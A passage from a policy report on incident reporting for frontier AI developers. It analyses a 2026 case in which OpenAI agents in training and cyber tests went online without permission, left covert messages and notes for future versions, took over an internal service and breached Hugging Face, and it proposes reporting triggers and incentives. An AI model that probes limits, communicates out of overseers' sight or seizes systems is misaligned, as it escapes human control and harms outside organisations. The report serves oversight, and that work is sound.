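Gomez and colleagues blame missed incidents on four patterns in how reporting rules are designed. One is that the rules require confirmed harm, even where the developer can see only the start of an incident.

Judging every incident separately is another problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI might have led OpenAI's staff to connect the odd events they saw over six weeks.

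Some thresholds are also impractical. A developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether it has breached a law protecting fundamental rights. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is easy to measure, but it is so high that it leaves out a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm to some of them. The financial rules again offer a compromise, with several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours or a cost above €100,000.

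The fourth pattern is that the rules apply to events, but some harms have no clear beginning. If a small share of a chatbot's users is always in distress, a rule requiring a report whenever harm occurs would trigger one every day. Gomez and colleagues propose copying how banks handle fraud. A bank always loses some money to fraud, so it sets a tolerance and escalates when losses exceed it. An AI developer would similarly report an unusual rise in the rate of a problem.

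The same method could detect changes in how agents behave. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) looks back at a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. As the run went on, agents probed the systems around them more often, and severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common. A reporting threshold for either rate might have prompted a report before any agent broke into anything. But OpenAI looked back using monitoring it had improved with lessons from the attack, so it might not have noticed the trend at the time.

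Gomez and colleagues conclude that governments need agreed definitions and better data before triggers can work. Gomez and Machado add that it must be clear who holds which data at each stage of an incident. These needs are a good reason to delay triggers based on users' psychological distress, which OpenAI and Anthropic measure differently. They are a weaker reason to delay all triggers, because a developer can report that an agent took over a server before developers agree on a scale of harm.

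### Finding patterns across companies

A failure that looks trivial at one company may be important if three others have seen it too, and only someone who receives reports from all four can make that connection. But counting reports can mislead. Suppose one developer reports 12 cases of agents using other people's accounts and another reports six. If the first ran its agents 40 million times and the second 10 million times, the second has twice the rate, 0.6 cases per million runs against 0.3. The receiving body therefore needs regular figures on how often each company runs its agents, as well as reports of what went wrong.

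Abraham and colleagues make this argument for AI incidents in general. Their six phases describe how far a type of incident has developed:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, though cases may exist.
- Rare occurrence: a few cases appear, with no sustained growth.
- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and nothing yet controls them.
- Endemic and unmitigated: incidents continue at a steady, high rate.
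- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
- Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and minor.

Each phase suggests a different response. Officials might only watch for new cases of a rare problem, but investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

Abraham and colleagues used data on self-driving cars to check whether press reports are good enough to identify the phase. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the distance driven each year. The researchers compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, from January 2019 to February 2025.

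The monthly counts from the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 is no linear relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Allowing for the time journalists take to publish raised the correlation only to 0.20. When the researchers used each source separately to assign a phase to each month, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. More than half of the months fell in the phase with no known incidents according to the press-based data, but none did according to the compulsory reports.

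The researchers also divided the number of incidents in the database by the distance driven. The raw count stayed almost flat, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. They take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects wider use rather than greater danger. However, the fall was small enough that it could be due to chance, so the example is more useful for illustrating why distance matters than as evidence that the cars became safer.

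Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source of evidence. To show how, they read the database's reports and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the spread of Cruise's cars in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. An expert can see that a company has launched a new service, which a formula based on press reports may miss. But they had already seen the official collision data when they picked these turning points, so their evidence that experts would do better is much weaker than their evidence that automatic thresholds fail on press reports.

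Expert judgement is also too slow for the first report, so the engineer who first sees an odd event needs a rule for when to report it. Judgement suits the receiving body, which has to decide whether reports from several companies form a pattern.

### Should near misses be compulsory to report?

The Future Society (2026) lists precautionary versus purely reactive incident management as a contested question. The clearest example is the dispute over near misses. In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI recommended that governments make near misses reportable, including those in training, testing and internal use. It pointed out that the public had learned about recent incidents only from researchers, government testers and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious near misses.

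The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, disagrees. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) accepts that near misses can matter for safety but argues that voluntary sharing generally suits them better than mandatory reporting. It warns that officials will struggle to find the important reports if the law requires too many, and that companies will interpret vague legal terms differently. Companies may also tell one another less if anything they share could create a legal duty to report.

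The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow rule because they would have to file the reports. Their worry about volume is still reasonable, as the 998 false alarms in the invented example illustrate. But voluntary sharing has already been tried. The members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about safety risks, yet Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026.

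Voluntary reporting has had mixed results in other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* finds that near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary, and aviation's best-known scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 American companies, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. It proposed combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

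A combination also makes sense for frontier developers. The law could require them to report a short list of near misses that staff can recognise from plain facts, and leave other anomalies to voluntary sharing. This would meet most of the Forum's objection to broad and vague rules. It would not fully satisfy the Forum, because companies would lose the freedom to dismiss a listed event as unimportant. That freedom is the main problem with a voluntary system, as OpenAI's decision to let its test continue on 27 June suggests.

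GovAI's proposal to cover training and internal use may matter more than its proposal to cover near misses. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training, and the main model in the attack was never meant for release. A rule limited to released products would not have covered those early signs, even if it included every near miss.

### A short report first

The Forum also warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require a company to know the cause already. One answer is a short notice, sent within a day, in which the developer would state what its staff saw, when they saw it, what they have stopped and what they do not yet know. A fuller report would follow the investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest this approach when writing a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem.

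Short notices also make a broad trigger more manageable. Suppose an analyst can read each notice in 20 minutes and asks for a full report on a tenth of the 1,017 cases. Reading the notices takes about 45 working days, and studying 102 full reports at one day each takes another 102. One analyst could do this in a year, whereas studying every case in full would take four or five years. This approach depends on choosing the right tenth, since an analyst who misreads a notice can miss a serious case that met the trigger.

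Proposals differ on how fast the notice should come. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could allow a more relaxed timetable. A relaxed timetable may be fine for helping governments write better laws, but it is too slow for a warning, because OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face only six days after staff found that they had taken over the internal service.

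A short notice could easily become a formality. To prevent this, the follow-up form could require the company to say whether any other team had seen related behaviour and to name the teams it asked. At OpenAI, this requirement might have led staff to connect the events of May, June and July.

### An illustrative instrument for AI

The four questions below illustrate how the IHR's decision instrument might work for AI. No government or company has adopted them. Two yes answers would require a short notice within 24 hours of staff first seeing the behaviour, so a company could not delay the notice by prolonging its assessment. One yes and at least one unknown would require a confidential call to the receiving body. An unknown would not count as a yes, because staff will rarely know at first whether other developers have the same problem.

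The table applies the questions to what OpenAI's staff had seen by each date.

| Question | Around 26 May | 27 June | 5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an AI system get past a limit on what it could reach or control, or fail to do so only by luck? | Yes. Agents had gone online without permission. | Yes. Agents were using a shared service to reach other parts of the network. | Yes. Agents had taken control of the service. |
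| Was the behaviour something the developer had not planned for or could not explain? | Yes. An agent was using an improvised message board. | Arguable. The test was about hacking, but nobody had planned the message board. | Yes. The test did not call for taking over OpenAI's own service. |
| Could it affect people or systems outside the company? | Yes. Agents could reach the public internet. | Unknown. Responders had seen activity only inside the research network. | Unknown. Responders had not yet understood the earlier internet access. |
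| Could other developers have the same problem? | Unknown. | Unknown. | Yes. The service ran on another company's software, which had a flaw. |
| Result | Notice | Notice or call | Notice |

The earliest notice would have been due around 27 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The team that saw the behaviour would have needed to know about the questions, so the duty would have to apply to researchers as well as security staff. The result for 27 June depends on how the responder reads the second question. A responder who considered all hacking normal in a hacking test could answer no, but would still have to call. If the responder had heard what colleagues saw in May, the answer to the third question would have been yes and the notice would have been compulsory.

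Under these questions, deciding to report is also separate from deciding to stop a test. The on-call staff on 27 June had to decide whether to interrupt an expensive test, and they had some reason to wait for stronger evidence. Sending a short notice costs much less than interrupting a test, so it should require less evidence.

Suppose an engineer forgets to block one website and an agent in a test downloads a manual from it. The agent got past a limit, but the explanation is obvious and the download affects nobody, so only one answer is yes and the developer does not need to report it. If an outside firm had built the same test for several developers, the answer to the fourth question would also be yes. The developer would then have to report the event even though it looked harmless, and the others could check whether their own tests were connected to the internet.

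The instrument may work less well than these examples suggest, because its questions were written with knowledge of the events of 2026. OpenAI is developing its own severity-based internal triggers for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round limits. Developers could test both approaches on a random sample of several hundred past anomalies. Staff from different companies would answer the questions separately, without knowing how each case ended, and the results would show how often they agreed and how many notices the receiving body should expect.

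## Why would a developer disclose what its competitors could use?

A developer that reports a failure suffers most of the harm from disclosure, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. It has a commercial reason to report only if it expects the failure to become public anyway or gets something in return. Laws can strengthen both reasons, but a badly designed penalty for not reporting also gives developers a reason not to look for failures.

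### What a report can cost

When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach, it gave its competitors information that a company would normally keep secret, including that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by methods it had not intended. Competitors can use this warning to check their own training, but they also learn something about how OpenAI trains its agents.

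On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's public announcement, the attorneys general of 15 states sent the company a letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, told it to preserve 11 categories of material, and asked it to stop this kind of testing. They quoted the announcement in several of their demands.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) uses OpenAI's blog post to define the incident, but also demands all material on the unreleased model, documents on any other intrusion by OpenAI's models, and the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. One disclosure therefore exposed the company to questions about all its other incidents. The demand for names could also make staff more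 reluctant to put their concerns in writing.

California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the beginning of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers. In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, had also served a subpoena.

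OpenAI would probably have faced an investigation even if it had stayed silent. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and told the FBI, and the attorneys general drew not only on OpenAI's disclosure but also on Hugging Face's technical report and on press interviews with people who knew OpenAI's practices. A company has more to lose by reporting an incident nobody else has noticed, because without the report there might be no investigation.

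Reports can also alert possible claimants. By 30 September, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball. Some may not have known that an agent had bypassed their security or disrupted their service.

The evidence on customers and share prices is older and comes from ordinary security breaches, since OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in July whose price could reflect investors' reaction. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites research finding that some breaches significantly reduced a company's market value. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives the example of Egghead.com, an online retailer that faced a customer backlash after a hack in 2000 and later filed for bankruptcy. The public knew about these breaches, and a confidential report should do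 less damage. But worry about sales or share price may be enough to keep a company silent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*.

The same analysis lists antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, among the legal risks that firms perceive. A developer is unlikely to break antitrust law by warning its rivals about a fault. The risk is greater if the companies then agree, during a call, to delay their next models, since that would limit competition between their products. The evidence is about what companies fear, which can be enough for their lawyers to advise against the call.

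### When reporting pays

A simple model shows how these losses affect the decision. Suppose a developer finds a failure that nobody outside the company knows about. If it discloses the failure, it loses *c* and gains a benefit *b*. If it hides the failure, then with probability *p* the failure becomes known anyway, and the developer loses *c* plus an extra *k* for having hidden it, such as a fine or lost trust.

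Reporting costs *c* − *b*, and hiding costs *p*(*c* + *k*) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when:

*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*c* + *k*)

The table uses invented amounts, which could be millions of dollars.

| Situation | *c* | *k* | *b* | Reporting pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Only companies that report get a benefit | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.20 |
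| Disclosure costs half as much for everyone | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The extra cost of hiding doubles | 40 | 120 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Disclosure costs half as much, and hiding carries a much smaller extra cost | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the starting case, the company reports only if it thinks the failure has more than a 40% chance of coming out. A benefit of 20 for reporting halves this threshold to 20%. The benefit could be access to other developers' tests, much as some countries want vaccines in return for sharing flu viruses. It could also be legal protection given only to companies that report. This encourages reporting more than an equal cut in every company's losses would, because a general cut also reduces the losses of companies that are caught hiding failures.

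The last row shows that a law could leave companies with less reason to report than they had at the start. If the law reduces the burden of disclosure but also forgives companies that reported only after someone caught them, the threshold rises to 0.5.

Existing fines are small compared with what disclosure could cost. If disclosing an incident cost a developer $40 million, and being caught hiding it cost the same $40 million plus California's maximum fine of $1 million, reporting would be cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure were above about 98%. Lost trust would add to the cost of hiding, but nobody can calculate in advance by how much.

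The model also includes only the company's own costs. In the starting case, a developer with a 30% chance of exposure would stay silent even if its warning could prevent far greater damage to a competitor's customers. This gap between private and public costs is the main economic argument for compulsory disclosure.

### Penalties and the effort to look

Laxminarayan and Malani, two of the researchers behind the meningitis study, had earlier built a similar model for governments. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2006), a government decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks and then whether to report what it finds. A report brings trade sanctions but also medical help that makes an epidemic less likely. Suppose help would cut the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 20%, and an epidemic would cost 200. The help is then worth 60, so the government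 reports if sanctions would cost less.

The trade losses can be very large. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism after it reported cholera in 1991, which was more than the epidemic itself cost in illness and lost work.

Sanctions also discourage governments from looking for outbreaks. A government that gains little from reporting an outbreak has less reason to find it, so the conditions that encourage reporting usually encourage surveillance too. Laxminarayan and colleagues concluded from the meningitis data that incentives probably matter more for prompt reporting in the long term than help with surveillance does.

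In the 2006 model, a penalty for concealment makes governments both report more and look harder for outbreaks. WHO cannot tell whether a government hid an outbreak or never noticed it, so the penalty applies to any country with an unreported epidemic. The result depends on this, because a government can then avoid the penalty only by finding outbreaks early.

California's 15-day deadline, by contrast, starts when the developer discovers an incident. Suppose the chance of exposure is 40% and the extra cost of hiding applies only to companies that knew. In the starting case, a company that looks, finds the failure and reports it pays 40, while one that never looks pays 16 on average (40% of 40). Looking makes financial sense only if finding the failure early saves the company more than 24 in other ways, such as by preventing a worse one.

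Doubling the penalty for knowing concealment leaves this gap at 24. Halving the cost of disclosure shrinks it to 12, even though both changes lower the reporting threshold to 0.25. Extending the original penalty to companies that should have known closes the gap, because a company that doesn't look then also faces a penalty of 40. A law that punishes only knowing concealment gives companies a reason not to look, so a reporting duty needs a duty to monitor, with penalties for missing what reasonable monitoring would have found. Deciding what is reasonable will be difficult while developers are still improving their monitoring.

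Laxminarayan and Malani doubt that penalties would work well against countries that conceal outbreaks. WHO can usually prove concealment only after an outbreak has become an epidemic, when the country is already suffering and other governments have restricted trade with it. A large AI developer is easier to penalise because it will usually still have money and customers when its concealment is discovered.

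The other main finding is that sanctions based on suspicion can encourage reporting. If a country is already losing trade because others fear an outbreak, it has less trade left to lose by confirming one. After July 2026, customers might similarly suspect every frontier developer of hiding failures, so a company would gain less by staying silent.

Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that WHO could use such suspicion by offering to audit countries that report no outbreaks. Suppose four AI developers have a 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% chance of hiding a serious failure, and customers know only that the average is 30%. The two safest developers accept an audit to show that they are better than average. That leaves two developers with an average of 45%, so the one at 40% also accepts, and only the worst remains unaudited. This works only if customers trust the auditors and are willing to switch developers.

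*Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), the later version of their model, finds that better detection may not increase disclosure, because a more convincing report can also bring heavier sanctions. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* suggests making sanctions proportional to the size of the outbreak when the government reports it. For AI, regulators could base their response on the damage done by the time the developer reports. Under that rule, if OpenAI had reported its agents' takeover of an internal service on 5 July, it would have faced a much milder response than it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

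### Whether rivals gain from sharing

Economists have also studied why competing companies share information about cyberattacks. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, two firms each choose how much to spend on security, and sharing lets part of one firm's spending protect the other. When they share, both spend less and can reach the same level of security at lower cost. But each firm does even better if it takes the other's information and withholds its own, so sharing breaks down without further incentives.

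A frontier developer could read every warning and send none. To discourage this, a reporting system could send urgent warnings to every developer but give the tests and detailed analysis only to contributors. This would be better than excluding non-contributors entirely, because they would then miss warnings that could protect the public from their models.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, sharing by one firm encourages the other to share and invest more, and sharing is worth more when customers can easily switch between products. They assume that sharing improves security across the industry, which increases demand for both firms' products, and that a leak hurts a firm less if its competitor has shared information too. This supports a duty that covers all developers at once, since a leak would hurt a company more if it were the only one to disclose.

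The two papers disagree mainly because Gordon and colleagues concentrate on the cost of security, while Gal-Or and Ghose concentrate on customers. Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that one firm profits from another's breach. Frontier developers sell similar products, so Gal-Or and Ghose's model seems to fit them better in that respect. But neither model covers what may be the most valuable secret in a report, the capabilities of an unreleased AI model.

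### How aviation protected people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took it over in 1976. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them for enforcement. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

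The scheme has received more than two million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year, though this number does not show how many accidents the scheme prevented. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine industries, credits the scheme with producing regular warnings about hazards and information unavailable elsewhere. The paper attributes this success to the limits on enforcement and to the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry.

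Few companies joined the railway scheme, which NASA also ran, even though it offered legal protection. The comparison of nine industries gives reasons to doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join such a scheme, because they compete over technology and already disclose little about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. A regulator that works very closely with the companies it oversees may also become too sympathetic to them.

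The more useful lesson may be to give people several ways to report. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. Researchers estimated that its channels captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A researcher at an AI company might similarly report something its managers would rather not disclose.

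### How nuclear operators review one another

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years. The institute keeps its ratings confidential from the public, but insurers take them into account, so a poor rating costs the operator money. Operators created a similar worldwide association in 1989, after Chernobyl.

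Unplanned shutdowns at US plants fell steeply over the next two decades, but regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline can't be credited to the institute alone. Its reviews also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

Most US utilities then sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility lost few customers by helping another. Utilities also knew that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share this concern, but they compete directly for customers and are unlikely to let a rival's engineers study their training systems. Outside evaluators could do the inspections instead, and insurers or large customers could reward good results without publishing them.

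### Cybersecurity centres and their legal protection

American companies share warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres, most of which serve a single industry. Gal-Or and Ghose record that 19 technology companies announced one in January 2001. They also describe two failures at CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws. In January 2003, the security company NGSS accused CERT of passing its reports to possible competitors, and eventually cut ties. In the other case, a hacker intercepted details of a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted them publicly. Even one leak from a receiving body can increase the harm that companies expect from every later report.

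Participation can also fall without a scandal. The US government runs an automated exchange for technical signs of cyberattacks, such as the addresses attackers use. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume shared fell by more than 90% from 2020 to 2022.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share cyber threat information. Mayer Brown (2025) lists protection from liability, antitrust claims and public-records requests, along with limits on how regulators can use the information. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) notes that companies must make reasonable efforts to remove unnecessary personal information, and that the antitrust protection does not cover coordinating on prices or products.

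The protection has repeatedly lapsed. Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025, and companies went without its protection for six weeks, according to CNAS (2026), a research centre in Washington. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026. President Trump signed a retroactive extension on 3 February (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). Companies that had kept sharing during the gaps regained their protection, but they could not have known they would when they decided to share. The extension ran only until 30 September 2026 (Global Finance, *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline*, 2026).

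Even when it is in force, the Act would probably cover only some AI reports. A warning that agents had exploited a particular software flaw looks like information about a cyber threat, but an explanation of how training had made the agents more likely to attack probably does not, even though other developers might find it more useful. AI developers would need a law that explicitly covers incidents and near misses and does not expire every few months.

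The US government also no longer relies only on voluntary cybersecurity reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes a series of federal reporting mandates for selected industries. But 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

### Anonymity among a handful of companies

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but if only five frontier developers take part in an AI scheme, a random guess at a report's source will be right a fifth of the time. The details of the report will often make guessing much easier. A report that mentions an unreleased model, an unusual test or a particular testing partner could identify its source to any competitor that follows the industry closely. Engineers also move between these companies and may recognise an incident they worked on.

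In IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and co-authors suggest removing developers' names from potentially damaging information to protect their reputations. This would still help against journalists and customers, who know less than competitors do, but it would not protect what the report contains. Their idea of giving different recipients different information is more promising for protecting the contents. The receiving body could see the full transcript, while competitors would receive only what they needed to check their own models.

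Rules on how warnings may be used should therefore provide most of the protection that anonymity provides in aviation. Developers that join could sign a contract not to use a warning against the company that sent it, whether in advertising, sales pitches or lawsuits. The contract would be easier to enforce against advertising than against a research team that quietly learns from a competitor's mistake.

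Kolt and co-authors also propose a kind of bond, which each developer would pay in advance and get back in instalments if it took part in good faith. In the simple model, losing the bond would add to the extra cost of hiding a failure, so it would deter a developer only if concealment might come to light. The bond has an advantage over a fine because the scheme already holds the money.

### Does safe harbour protect negligence?

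A safe harbour limits how a report can be used in legal action against the party that made it. People commonly fail to report incidents because they fear legal consequences. In a survey cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Kolt and co-authors recommend similar protection for AI developers.

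A safe harbour could also deprive victims of evidence. Suppose OpenAI had reported on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If Hugging Face later sued, the notice would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger before it restarted its tests on 7 July. A safe harbour that kept the notice out of court could make it harder to hold OpenAI responsible for the restart.

Fear of consequences can also make companies more careful. The same comparison cites research finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, possibly because companies improved their security. Full immunity would remove some of that pressure. Lawmakers may also struggle to combine learning and punishment in one scheme, and the comparison found few schemes in other industries that manage both.

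The best compromise is to protect the notice but leave the underlying conduct open to legal action. Hugging Face could not use the notice as an admission, but it could still obtain OpenAI's logs and emails, question OpenAI's staff and sue over the decision to restart the tests. The protection should apply only to prompt and honest reports, and a company that fails to warn the people affected should lose it. It should not cover deliberate or reckless harm.

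Victims would still lose something under this rule, since a notice can show them which records to ask for. But without protection, the developer might never have written the notice, and a warning that prevents the attack helps a possible victim more than better evidence afterwards. This argument fails if developers stop keeping the underlying records. Companies that fear lawsuits sometimes document less, so a safe harbour should also require developers to preserve their logs.

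### Who else can reveal a failure

Victims, employees and outside testers can all raise the chance that a hidden failure comes out. But Hugging Face was unusual among the victims of 2026 in noticing its intruders, and people outside a developer may never notice a failure that stays within its own systems.

Employees know more than outsiders about a developer's failures and may reveal them. Before OpenAI published its technical report, people familiar with its practices told Reuters that an agent had left notes for future versions of itself. If five people know about a failure and each has an independent 10% chance of revealing it, the chance that it becomes public is 41%, just above the threshold in the starting case. If two people know, the chance is 19%.

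A company can reduce this chance by punishing staff who talk. Duball cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, but other employees may now hesitate to give evaluators documents that nobody has cleared.

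California protects safety staff who go to the Attorney General, but that protection may not cover staff who go to a private evaluator. A law could extend it to staff who go to named evaluators that have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. This would also help the evaluators, who depend on the developer for access and can miss a failure if staff are afraid to tell them where to look.

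## Who would receive the reports and warn other developers?

No existing organisation is ready to both collect incident reports and warn other developers on its own. The EU's AI Office can demand answers from developers but does not routinely warn their competitors. The Frontier Model Forum passes information between competitors but cannot make them share it. Outside assessors who work inside a company can see a great deal, but the company can restrict what they pass on. A working system would probably need parts of all three.

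### What the job involves

WHO's work on outbreak reports includes six tasks that a receiving body for AI would also have to do.

| Task | What it would mean for AI | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports at any hour | Someone answers when an engineer calls at 3 am on a Sunday. | Staff and money |
| Protect confidences | Company names and transcripts stay secret, even if a claimant's lawyer asks for them. | Legal power, as well as good security |
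| Check claims | Staff ask follow-up questions and read the underlying records. | Trust if the company is willing, legal power if it is not |
| Seek outside evidence | Staff follow the press and talk to security researchers, customers and victims. | Skilled staff |
| Combine reports | Staff notice that several companies have described the same fault. | Skilled staff, and regular figures on how much each company uses its agents |
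| Warn others when the reporter objects | Competitors hear about a failure that the company wanted to keep quiet. | Legal power, or a contract signed in advance |

Combining reports may be the hardest task to staff, because many of the people who can tell whether two transcripts show the same failure already work for developers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mandate to report does not create the capacity to respond, and recommends developing the two together.

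A receiving body cannot guarantee that the sender of a report will stay anonymous if a state attorney general can subpoena its files. Lawmakers would have to protect those files from subpoena as well as give developers a safe harbour.

Checking a company's claim can be easy when the company cooperates. METR received most of OpenAI's transcripts only after pointing out gaps in what it had, and a company with something to hide could have refused to send more. The body receiving the reports would then need a legal right to the records, or help from a regulator that has one.

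WHO's right to warn other states over a country's objection comes from the International Health Regulations. Among AI companies, a contract could work nearly as well. On joining, each developer would agree that the body receiving the reports may, after hearing its objections, warn other developers if one of them has seen the same failure, someone outside the company is in danger, or the company has not contained the problem. But a developer could refuse to join, or leave before it had an embarrassing incident to report. The contract would therefore work best alongside a law requiring developers to belong to such a scheme.

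### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already have a private channel for sharing information under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. The Forum, which runs the scheme, says its legal and technical arrangements let members talk candidly while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law.

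The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each category would have included what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June 2026, when agents in a cyber test were using a shared service to leave messages and reach other parts of the network.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Would it cover the events of 27 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, and corrupted training data | Arguably. The agents were not working as intended, but the examples are all attempts to get past a model's safeguards. |
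| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack | Probably not. This category concerns people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them. |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons, hacking, and models acting autonomously | Probably. The agents were hacking and acting without instructions. |

OpenAI could therefore have used the agreement to warn its competitors that day, but a voluntary agreement did not oblige it to.

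Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. All nine must serve safety or security, so a member could not use a competitor's failure in a sales pitch. The limit is harder to apply inside a research team, because members may create training data to correct known safety gaps, and the same data might also make a model better at its ordinary work. The Forum's brief does not explain how anyone would detect misuse.

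The brief calls the first year's results promising and credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gives no example of an improvement, no count of the warnings shared and no measure of how quickly members shared them. It also does not indicate whether any member only receives information. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys developers' safety practices, had already found the details of how members used the agreement unclear. The brief dates from May 2026, so it contains no evidence about how the channel worked during the July attack.

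The agreement also leaves out several organisations that needed a warning in 2026, such as the testing company Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute and Hugging Face. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members either. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers and is exploring some sharing with governments. But its members would still control it, and its staff would presumably struggle to send a warning that one of the largest members opposed.

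Other industry groups may divide developers further. *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* (Uko, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies formed the alliance after the Hugging Face breach. Digi.no's *KI-giganter inngår samarbeid etter historisk dataangrep* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceXAI among its members. Its stated purpose is to build AI tools for cyber defence that security teams can inspect and change, which is useful but different from exchanging warnings. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three companies want to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. That body could agree on what a warning should contain, but, like the Forum, it would have difficulty acting against a founder's wishes.

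### Government bodies and outside assessors

The table compares the main candidates by who funds them, who could keep them quiet and which developers they would miss.

| Candidate | Who pays | Who could silence it | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Its members | xAI, Chinese developers and most smaller firms |
| EU AI Office | The EU budget | The European Commission's leadership; confidentiality rules also limit it | Developers that keep their models off the EU market |
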